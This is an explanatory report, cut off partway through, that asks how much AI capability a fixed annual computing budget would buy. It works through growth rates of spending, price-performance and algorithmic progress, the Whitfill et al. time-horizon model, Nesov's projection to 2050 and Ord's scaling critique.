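# What a fixed annual budget for AI computing would buy in capability

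## How spending becomes capability, and how fast both have grown

Developers build modern AI systems by running a learning procedure over very large amounts of data on specialised chips. A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Since 2020, the leading developers have increased training compute about fivefold each year, mainly by spending more. Their models have become far more capable over the same period, and computing is a large part of most explanations for the improvement.

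Under a fixed annual budget, developers would spend the same amount on AI computing every year, in constant dollars. They would still buy new chips and train new models, and researchers would still look for better methods. Current spending is far from fixed. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *The finances of AI*, a running collection of estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. If annual spending stayed at its 2026 level, how much better would AI get each year, and could it plausibly improve a hundredfold by 2036?

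### From dollars to capability

Money turns into ability by way of two multiplications and a last step that nobody can yet write down exactly:

physical compute = dollars × price-performance

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic progress since a base year

capability = some function of effective compute

Price-performance is the computing power that a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. That dollar has to cover more than chips. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre, which draws about as much power as a million US homes, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, with servers making up 60% of the total cost of ownership. The rest includes buildings, cooling and electricity, which do not get cheaper as fast as chips do.

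Algorithmic progress means better methods and data that reach the same performance with less computing. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, and methods have improved since the base year so that reaching any given test score takes a third of the computing it took then. The model's effective compute is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the amount researchers would have needed to get the same result with the old methods. Researchers infer effective compute by comparing how much computing older and newer models needed to reach the same score, so every estimate depends on which score they chose.

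The step from effective compute to capability is the least precise. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from the compute, data and parameters used to train it, cover part of this step. But that error measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a small improvement in it can mean a large or very small improvement in the work the model can do. To measure capability itself, analysts mostly use two metrics. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The time horizon, devised by the evaluation group METR, is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would need.

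The chain from spending to capability is mostly multiplication, so its growth factors (the number by which each quantity multiplies in a year) multiply too. If spending triples, price-performance rises 1.5x and methods double the value of each operation, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 1.5 × 2 = 9. Under a fixed annual budget, the spending factor is 1 and growth comes only from the other two. It is less clear whether those two would stay as high, since researchers find better methods partly by testing ideas on the chips the budget pays for.

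### One budget, several uses

Companies divide their computing between final training runs, which produce the models they release, experiments (testing research ideas, generating synthetic data, training models that never ship) and inference, which is running finished models to answer questions or do tasks. Final training runs take a small part. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to final training runs. The shares at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%.

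These shares are rough. For OpenAI, Epoch AI took the company's total 2024 computing bill from press reports and separately estimated the training cost of each model released between April 2024 and March 2025. The Chinese companies disclosed their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong, but the costs of their training runs are also estimates. One family of video models accounts for much of MiniMax's higher share; excluding it from the training total lowers the share to about 12%. Because the data cover three companies and have wide error bars, they support only the broad conclusion that most of the money goes to experiments and other research before the final run begins.

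Anthropic's IPO prospectus gives newer figures for the whole computing budget, including inference. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* attributes at most 27% of that to serving paying customers and at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds, to training, research and internal use. This breakdown is partly the outlet's own estimate. A year earlier, the serving share was as high as 44%. Press reports that Epoch AI collected before the filing put 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.7 billion for inference, which is consistent with a falling share for serving customers.

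The split matters under a fixed budget because a company can change it. A company whose final runs take a tenth of its research compute could train a model several times larger without spending more, if it were willing to cut its experiments sharply. In an analysis of the limits on computing growth, Epoch AI estimates that such shifts could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two after growth in a developer's total compute slows. A company can make such a shift only once, and running fewer experiments would probably leave it with weaker methods later.

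It also makes the compute of a single training run a poor measure of effort. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute on the final run of GPT-5 than on that of GPT-4.5. At the time, OpenAI's research compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion. Counting operations can also mislead for inference. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year while the raw computing power of its chips grew 2.6x. Chips evidently improved at serving agents in ways other than raw computing power.

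### How fast each link has grown

Most of the growth rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of estimates updated on 5 November 2026. The two company figures come from Epoch AI's work on AI finances later that month.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5x | since 2020 |
| Cost of training them | 3.5x | recent trend |
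| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | since 2024 |
| Computing power per dollar spent on AI chips | 1.49x | since 2023 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4x | recent trend |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3x | recent trend |
| Best ECI score | +14 points | since September 2024 |

In the first two rows, training compute grows 5x a year while its cost grows 3.5x, so each training dollar buys 5 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 1.43 times as much computing as the year before. That is close to the 1.49x that Epoch AI measures directly from chip sales, which is reassuring because the two numbers come from different data and somewhat different years. Because growth factors multiply, logarithms give each factor's share of the growth (ln 3.5 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.78). On this arithmetic, rising spending supplied nearly four fifths of the growth in training compute, and cheaper computing supplied the rest.

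Spending's share of the growth in training compute depends on the growth rates used. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x a year for training compute. With the cost trend held at 3.5x a year, the same arithmetic gives spending a share of about 90% at the low end and 70% at the high end. Spending growth is the larger part either way, and a fixed budget would remove it. A developer that kept both its spending and the split between uses constant would see training compute grow by about 1.4x or 1.5x a year instead of 5x.

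For the industry as a whole, the drop would be smaller. The computing power of newly sold chips has grown 2.5x a year. Dividing that by 1.49, the yearly growth in computing power per dollar, implies that spending on them has grown about 1.7x a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the same figure, 70% a year, for the capital spending of the large cloud companies. Spending therefore accounts for a little over half of the industry's growth in computing power (ln 1.68 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 0.57). The leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the industry's because they have taken a rising share of its chips.

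Epoch AI also notes in the same piece that flat capital spending can still enlarge the world's stock of chips for years. If chips last five years, spending grew 1.7x a year before going flat, and price-performance keeps improving 1.49x a year, then after four years of flat spending the installed computing power is 7.9 times what it was at the start. Better price-performance accounts for a factor of 4.9. The remaining factor of 1.6 comes from replacing older, smaller purchases with full-sized new ones. After that, installed computing power grows only as fast as price-performance improves.

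Capability has also risen, though it is measured on a different kind of scale. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before they answer) in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen linearly by 14 points a year. Among models without such reasoning, the pace was 6 points a year. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The difference between the two rates is a reason for caution when converting compute into capability. Progress sped up because developers found a better way to use training compute and began using more compute while models were answering, not because training compute started growing more than twice as fast in late 2024.

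### Why spending might stop growing

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft do much of the buying. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined guidance for 2026 capital expenditure at $720–740 billion, up from a little over $640 billion at the start of the year. In the third quarter alone they spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined guidance slipped slightly between July and October because Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion. Microsoft blamed late deliveries of capacity by outside suppliers, so the cut does not indicate weaker demand.

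This spending is getting harder to pay for. Epoch AI calculated in June that the capital spending of these four companies and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The third-quarter accounts fit that forecast, at least for three of the companies. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of *Financial Times* reporting, puts the combined free cash flow (operating cash less capital spending) of Google, Meta and Amazon at minus $45.2 billion for the quarter, against plus $36.4 billion a year before. Microsoft's free cash flow stayed positive. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its results, though investors were also worried about slower growth in Google's search business. Alphabet and Meta both plan to raise money on a large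 scale. A company that spends more than it takes in can carry on by borrowing or selling shares, but it then depends on lenders and investors being willing to keep funding it.

Time is a separate obstacle. In its analysis of computing growth, Epoch AI argues that each step up in scale runs into something slower to build:

| Developer's investment in computing | What it has to wait for | Lead time |
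|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | renting chips | about zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buying chips | about half a year |
| $3 billion | a new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | a major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Overall, lead times grow by about a year with every tenfold increase in scale. Investors put in some money, wait for the resulting products to earn a return, and then decide on the next, larger round, because hardly anyone will commit a trillion dollars on the strength of a forecast. Longer lead times therefore mean fewer rounds per decade. On the trend that Epoch AI assumed, a developer would have had a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030. Allowing for lead times moves the date to about 2035.

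Epoch AI names several weaknesses in the argument. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, investors may learn to judge returns from benchmarks without waiting for a product launch, and each tenfold increase could add as little as four months of delay. The starting assumption that OpenAI's computing grows 2.2x a year also now looks too low. The more recent estimate is 3x, and Epoch AI notes that the company has committed to spending approximately $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025. Developers' spending therefore does not yet show a slowdown from lead times. Industry-wide data are more ambiguous. Additions of computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown 2.5x a year since. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

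Developers' share of the world's AI computing also limits how long they can grow faster than the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's tentative estimates, and the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. A company with a small share can outgrow the industry for a while by renting chips that would have gone to others. If OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20% and quadrupled their computing every year while the world total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their growth would be limited by growth in the world total.

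Sustaining 4x annual growth at that point would require the whole industry's capital spending to multiply by 4 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 2.7 every year. Epoch AI takes $1 trillion, close to 1% of gross world product, as a plausible starting point for 2027. Three years of 2.7x growth would raise that to about $19 trillion (our calculation), nearly a fifth of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

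### The case that revenue keeps paying

That last condition is less far-fetched than it would have seemed a few years ago. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025 and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. (The sum is approximate because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.) An earlier Epoch AI study commissioned by Google DeepMind, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, argued that scaling would probably continue to 2030 because revenues, on their existing trend, would by then justify training clusters costing more than $100 billion. The two companies' combined annualised revenue was already around that level by August 2026.

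Lenders have been willing to finance AI computing well ahead of revenue. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind that programme. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a special-purpose company that buys Google-designed chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the debt from the lease payments. Broadcom, which profits from selling the systems, backs $30 billion of the debt in case Anthropic stops paying. The other $4.5 billion lacks that backing and pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the backed debt. Epoch AI infers that financing is unlikely to be the binding constraint in the near term. Other buyers are planning on the same assumption. SpaceX, which now owns xAI,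 intends to raise its investment from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua.

Still, a loan of this kind only postpones the question of whether revenue can cover the spending. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing contracts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered, more than twice the company's annualized second-quarter revenue. Its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and, according to media reports, $16.8 billion in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* points out that growth was much slower in the third quarter and leaves open whether demand is nearing saturation. One quarter is weak evidence of saturation, particularly since Anthropic has told investors that it had too few chips to serve all its customers.

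Whatever happens next quarter, arithmetic makes indefinite growth unlikely. You and Bye calculate that revenue tripling every year would equal the present world economy in about six years. They conclude that within those six years either the growth slows or AI reshapes the economy, but they do not forecast that the tripling will continue. The budget could level off at a very high sum without a crash or a ban, which would be one of the less dramatic outcomes.

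### What a hundredfold in ten years requires

A quantity that grows 100-fold in ten years grows by an average factor of 100^(1/10) ≈ 1.58 a year, or 58%, and doubles about every 18 months (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.58 ≈ 1.5 years). Small differences in the yearly factor compound. Over a decade, 1.4x a year gives a 29-fold gain, 1.5x gives 58-fold and 1.7x gives just over 200-fold. Whether an input improves 40% or 70% a year therefore changes the ten-year gain by a factor of about seven.

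For compute, growth of 1.58x a year is modest by recent standards. Training compute, growing 5x a year, increases a hundredfold in under three years, and the computing power of newly sold chips, growing 2.5x a year, does so in about five. Even with spending frozen, the recent 1.49x annual gain in chip price-performance would nearly reach 1.58x, and algorithmic progress of 6% a year would close the gap for effective compute (1.58 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 1.06). All of this assumes that chips keep getting cheaper at the pace of the last three years, which is a large assumption.

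It is hard to say what a hundredfold gain in ability would mean. The ECI is an additive scale with an arbitrary zero point, so "a hundred times 166" is meaningless. At recent rates, training compute grows a hundredfold in about three years, and the best ECI score rises by about 40 points over the same period. Better methods and more experiments contribute to that rise along with compute. Time horizons do have a natural zero. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Newer models have since gone well past that mark. A hundredfold gain from half an hour would be fifty hours, more than a working week, and would take a little over four years if time horizons tripled each year. However, that growth rate comes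 from a period when budgets were growing fast, and time horizons only cover tasks that a tester can set and grade.

So the same phrase can describe a small request or an enormous one, depending on how someone thinks ability grows with effective compute. Someone who expects the two to rise in proportion will see a hundredfold gain in compute as a hundredfold gain in what AI can do, while someone who thinks each further step in ability requires ten times the compute of the step before will see it as two steps.

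## The view that capability grows only as fast as computing does

If researchers find better methods mainly by running experiments, and experiments need chips, a fixed annual budget would slow AI in two ways. Training runs would grow more slowly, and so would the stock of methods that make each run more effective. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) build a small mathematical model of this idea in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI agents' time horizon. These are logarithmic rates, so half of 4x a year is 2x a year.

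### Two equations

Let Y be the time horizon at 50% success, C the training compute, E the experiment compute and A the multiplier from algorithmic progress, so that A × C is effective compute. The model starts from two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, where λ and β are greater than zero

In the first equation, the horizon is a smooth but otherwise unspecified function F of effective compute. The second is a standard equation for the production of research ideas, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiment compute speeds up research. With λ = 1, doubling E doubles the pace, and with λ = 0.5 it raises the pace by about 41%. The exponent β sets how much harder new ideas become to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β, so each improvement slows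 the next one.

If E grows steadily, the growth of A settles at the rate where the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast. E^λ grows λ times as fast as E, and A^β grows β times as fast as A, which gives

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Now take the first equation. A 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by some percentage, γ, so the horizon grows at γ times the combined growth rates of C and A. If developers keep the same split between training and experiments, both kinds of compute grow at the same rate as the total, and

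growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of total research compute

This is a fixed proportion only if γ stays the same as models get larger. To support this, Whitfill and colleagues rely on two trends. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's research compute, which Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed from tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, also grew at a roughly steady exponential rate. If both grew at steady exponential rates, γ must have been constant over those years, and F must be a power law.

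OpenAI's trend lines show the horizon growing about as fast as compute. If the same ratio held under a fixed annual budget, where compute grows only as price-performance improves (recently 1.49x a year), horizons would grow about 1.5x a year and double every 21 months instead of every seven (our arithmetic).

### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when horizon is plotted against compute, both on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open models that each come in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

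They had to infer most of the horizons from benchmark scores. They assumed that a model's success rate falls with task length as steeply as it does, on average, in METR's own tasks, then solved for the horizon that would produce the observed score. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) warns that the errors can be large when a horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length. The researchers also ran Llama directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and they advise giving those results less weight.

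The test produced 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude of training compute. With a separate starting level for each pairing of model and benchmark, a shared slope explained most of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The points level off at the highest levels of compute, possibly because Meta trained the Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same body of text, which left the largest with little data for its size. When the researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same training error, R² rose to 0.949. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute with unchanged methods makes the horizon 10^0.45 ≈ 2.8 times longer.

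Some levelling-off remained even then. Whitfill and colleagues call the result broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive, because it rests on only two families.

Comparing models that use the same methods also bears on only one of the two equations. It can show how compute affects the horizon, but not where better methods come from. The paper justifies its claim that experiment compute drives better methods on the grounds that it is plausible and keeps the algebra simple. Steady trends cannot establish this claim either, because research staff and investment also grew quickly in those years.

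The model's doubling time of 21 months follows from its assumption that progress in methods slows along with growth in compute. Combining their slope with the horizon trend, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress has been worth about 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval of about 2x to 37x. If methods kept improving at 3.5x a year however little compute researchers had, the same slope would imply that horizons on a fixed budget grow about 2.1x a year, doubling every 11 months (our arithmetic).

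### Milestones under OpenAI's spending plan

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's forecast of its computing costs, which the news site *The Information* reported in September 2025. Under that forecast, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They assume that compute keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030, and that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows at its 2018–2025 rate throughout.

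AI agents would then reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as they would have if the old trend had continued. The delay would be two years for one-week tasks at the same reliability, and seven years for one-month tasks at 80% reliability.

The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the doublings they require remain when the slowdown begins. The published figures allow a rough check. A working month is about four working weeks, or two doublings, and the delay rises from two years for one-week tasks to four for one-month tasks. Each doubling therefore takes about a year longer than it would have on the old trend. METR's original paper found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, a gap of 2.3 doublings. That would make the delay for one-month tasks at 80% success a little over six years, close to the seven that the model gives.

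OpenAI also plans to keep increasing its spending, which would buy much more computing than a fixed budget. With flat spending, each doubling would take about 14 months longer than on the old trend, so the delays would grow even faster than under OpenAI's plan.

Others who apply a compute slowdown to METR's trend get a milder result. A comment under *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, allows for a year's head start from newer training methods. It forecasts that the horizons the older trend gives for 2030 will arrive between 2030 and 2032. Those horizons would be longer than one month at 50% success but shorter than one month at 80%. The post advises against extending trend lines much past one month of work, because by then AI would be automating significant parts of AI research.

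### Nesov's projection to 2050

In May 2025, six months before this model appeared, Vladimir Nesov, in *Slowdown After 2028*, had reached a similar picture by counting chips. He compared the largest systems that developers use, or would soon use, to train a single model:

| Year | Chips | Operations per second | Training compute of one model (FLOP) | Cost of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 24,000 A100s | 7 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^25 | not given |
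| 2024 | about 100,000 H100s | 1 × 10^20 | 3 × 10^26 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | 1.1 × 10^21 | 4 × 10^27 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 (projected) | not given | 1.5 × 10^22 | 5 × 10^28 | $140 billion |

From 2022 to 2026, the computing power of these systems grows about 3.55x a year, and recently their cost has grown 2.35x a year. At that pace, a system in 2030 would cost $770 billion. Nesov thought nobody could fund one unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. If funding stops rising at the 2028 level, computing power can grow only as computing gets cheaper, which he estimated would yield 1.4x a year.

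Training systems would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. At 1.4x a year, another 2,000-fold increase would take ln 2000 ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years, which is how *Slowdown After 2028* gets a date of about 2050.

Nesov expects the second 2,000-fold increase to add less capability than the first, because developers will have used up the natural text. The shortage comes sooner with "mixture of experts" models, which activate only a small part of the model for each word. They need less compute for the same quality but more text. If the active share matches that of one common design, he estimates that training with 4 × 10^27 FLOP would work best with about 400 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Recent developers reported training sets of 36 to 40 trillion. Experiments suggest that a model can read the same text about five times with little loss, which would make those sets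 equivalent to about 200 trillion tokens, half of what he estimates is needed. A 2028 model would need 1,400 trillion. One commenter doubted even the fivefold figure, because the experiments behind it used sets of under one trillion tokens, and very large collections may already repeat the same facts in different words.

The longest argument under the post was about the 1.4x figure. A commenter proposed working from the supply of chips instead of money. He guessed that over the long run, chip production would grow 1.3x a year and the performance of a given area of chip 1.2x, which together give about 1.56x. He suspected that Nesov had overlooked how far chip makers' profit margins would fall once demand stopped surging. Nesov replied that margins make up at most about 60% of a system's cost, so removing them entirely would give a one-time saving of 2.8 years out of 22.5.

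He conceded more on spending. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in today's money, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could each spend about $80 billion a year. If AI companies grew richer in the same way, their spending might rise 1.1x a year after 2028. Multiplying that by 1.4x gives about 1.55x a year, which would complete the second 2,000-fold increase around 2045 instead of 2050. The two then agreed this was roughly plausible.

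The concession doesn't change Nesov's figure for a fixed annual budget, which is still 1.4x. He reached 1.55x by letting spending grow by 10% a year. Another commenter thought even 1.4x might be too high, because chip makers fund research from sales, so flat sales would mean flat research budgets. Nesov answered that 1.4x was an anchor for discussion, and that a weaker trend in price-performance would only make the slowdown worse. A later section covers how well that trend would hold under flat spending.

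His date for the levelling-off now looks less reliable than his arithmetic. In the comments, he suggested that the winning AI companies could plausibly bring in about $100 billion a year in revenue if their products did not get much better. You and Bye estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic together had already reached that level by August 2026. So spending may keep rising past 2028 and level off at a higher sum. The long wait would then begin later, but it would last just as long once spending stopped growing.

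### Which doubts about reasoning training have aged

Another reason for Nesov's pessimism was doubt about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the method behind reasoning models. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeeded. In spring 2025 there was no public evidence that RLVR kept working beyond a modest amount of training, and reasoning models had not yet shown sustained progress after their first success.

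Later work has made the first of these doubts outdated. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve they fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. They also note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1.

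Their curve does flatten, however. It has the form

gain = (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where gain is the rise in the share of problems solved, R₀ is the share solved at the start, C is the compute spent, and C_mid is the compute at which half the possible gain has arrived. B sets how steeply the curve rises, and A, which here is unrelated to algorithmic progress, is the ceiling. Some flattening is unavoidable, because no model can solve more than 100% of a test. But the ceiling was well below that, at 61% for their best recipe. It moved when they changed the method (more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer had raised it from 52%), and larger models had higher ceilings. Khatri and colleagues therefore answer the doubt about scaling without showing that reasoning training can grow indefinitely on one model.

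The doubt about whether progress would continue is also gone. METR (2026) reported in January that time horizons had increased about sixfold in the nine months since its original paper. Developers were also improving the underlying models during that time, so reasoning training cannot account for all of the gain.

Researchers still disagree about Nesov's third doubt, that RLVR mostly draws out abilities the base model already had. His evidence was based on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Trained models did better when allowed a few attempts, but the base model overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. If this held in general, training would make a model more reliable at problems it could already solve now and then, and the base model would limit which problems it could solve.

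*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that falling scores at high k do not prove this. Suppose a model solves a problem once in eight tries. Its chance of at least one success in 256 tries is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is practically 1, so further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256. But that training can narrow the range of solutions the model tries, so that it fails other problems it could solve before. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight tries, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Ordinary training also made some problems solvable that the base model had failed in 256 attempts, though the model stopped solving a larger number of others. These results show that RLVR can add abilities, but they come from a single 7-billion-parameter mathematics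 model, so they are weak evidence of how many it adds to the largest models.

Other papers reach similar conclusions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR builds new abilities by combining simpler steps that a model has mastered. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees with Nesov that the standard recipe learns nothing from problems the model never solves, but argues that ordering the problems suitably can get past this. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that how severe the limit is depends on the base model, the task and the length of training. It also cites evidence that reasoning learned this way helps much less with general questions than with checkable ones, so Nesov's related worry that such training does not generalise far beyond mathematics and coding still has some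 support.

On a fixed budget, the shortage of text matters less if RLVR creates abilities, because developers can put their slowly growing compute into it and need less new text. If RLVR only draws out abilities the base model already has, gains will depend on base models, and the data for training those is running short.

### Where the assumptions are weakest

The main model assumes that new methods come from experiment compute alone. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research staff, using estimates for OpenAI in which labour carries about two thirds of the weight and the number of employees grows 1.6x a year. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference widens as compute growth slows further. If compute growth fell from 4x a year to 1.49x while hiring continued as before, the horizon would keep about 39% of its old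 growth rate, against 29% in the main model (our arithmetic from their figures). A company that stopped expanding its computing budget might well stop hiring too, which would bring the result closer to the main model's.

The power law is less certain. Because the data level off slightly, Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which γ declines as compute grows. It fits a little better, with an R² of 0.972, and it raises the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven. The two curves are hard to tell apart on the existing data, yet their forecasts differ by five years, which is a good reason not to rely on any particular date. METR's January note raises the opposite possibility, that horizons will at some point grow faster than exponentially. They would have to if a fully general AI had an infinite time horizon, and there is a good argument that it would.

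Horizons have recently grown faster than the steady trend the model assumes. A sixfold rise in nine months is equivalent to about 11x a year. OpenAI's research spending was on course to grow 1.8x between 2024 and 2025, and price-performance rose 1.49x, so the company could buy about 2.7 times as much compute. If horizons only kept pace with compute, they should have grown by about that much. The comparison is loose, because several companies built the leading models and METR says that many people overstate the precision of its measurements. A defender of the model could also argue that reasoning training expanded rapidly from a very small base, which no company can repeat at the same speed, so the old ratio should return. If it does not, the model underestimates what each unit of compute achieves.

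An AI that reached a one-month horizon, in 2033 or at any other date, could do a well-specified task that takes a person a month, but that is less than doing a person's job for a month. METR notes that all its tasks are self-contained, while most human work lasting months requires collaboration.

Forecasts may also be too high if they treat algorithmic progress as one number that keeps multiplying. Nesov argues in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that many improvements help only the models and tests of their time, whereas cheaper computing helps everything that comes later. He compares this to a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after, but does not end up with a thousand times as much fruit. His main example is a direct comparison that found a total gain of about 5x from six years of changes to the standard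 model design, or 1.3x a year. That comparison leaves out mixture of experts and better training data, and a commenter replied with cases in which gains had compounded for at least three years.

As Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge, the model also rules out software feedback, in which AI does the research and improves its own methods without more chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that such feedback is possible but calls a shortage of compute the best objection. The two sides therefore disagree about how far clever researchers, human or artificial, can make up for experiments they lack the compute to run.

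Finally, the effects of slower compute growth would take time to appear. The model treats the adjustment as immediate, on the grounds that it takes only months while compute is growing fast, but compute would no longer be growing fast under a fixed budget. A commenter under *Slowdown After 2028* guessed, with low confidence, that if companies froze both compute and hiring, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve, partly because the companies would learn to use what they had more efficiently.

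The equation for research ideas can reproduce that guess. If experiment compute had been growing 4x a year and then froze, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve after 0.72 ÷ λ years (our calculation). That is about nine months if λ is 1 and nearly two and a half years if λ is 0.3. If cheaper chips kept experiment compute growing 1.49x a year, the halving would take 1.3 ÷ λ years, or more than four years if λ is 0.3. In that case, horizons would grow by well over the long-run 1.5x a year for much of the first decade of a fixed budget.

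## The view that each further gain costs exponentially more

Whitfill and colleagues base their model on the length of task an AI can do, which has grown about as fast as compute. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, starts instead from the error a language model makes when it predicts text, which falls very slowly as compute grows. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay released by Forethought, he calls AI scaling both "shockingly impressive" and "shockingly unimpressive". Progress has been remarkable per year but poor per unit of compute, and developers have hidden the poor returns by using many times more compute.

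Ord's simplest example is the GPT series. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each a very noticeable improvement on the model before, and each took about 70 times as much training compute. He remarks that in most fields, people would expect to notice an improvement after using 70 times the resources. He makes the same point about the chart OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Accuracy on a mathematics test rises in a straight line, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. Computer scientists usually take such exponential growth in resources as a sign of brute force.

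With training compute growing 5x a year, a 70-fold increase takes about two years and seven months. Under a fixed annual budget, with compute growing 1.49x a year, the same increase takes nearly 11 years (our arithmetic).

### A million times the compute for half the error

Ord's main evidence is the scaling law that started the race for larger models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on web text and measured their loss, a number that is zero for a model that predicts every token with certainty and rises as its predictions get worse. When they divided the compute well between model size and data, they found

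L ∝ C^(−0.050)

where L is the loss and C the training compute. To halve L, a developer has to multiply C by a factor k for which k^(−0.05) = 1/2. That gives k = 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about 1.05 million. On the published graph, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises a millionfold.

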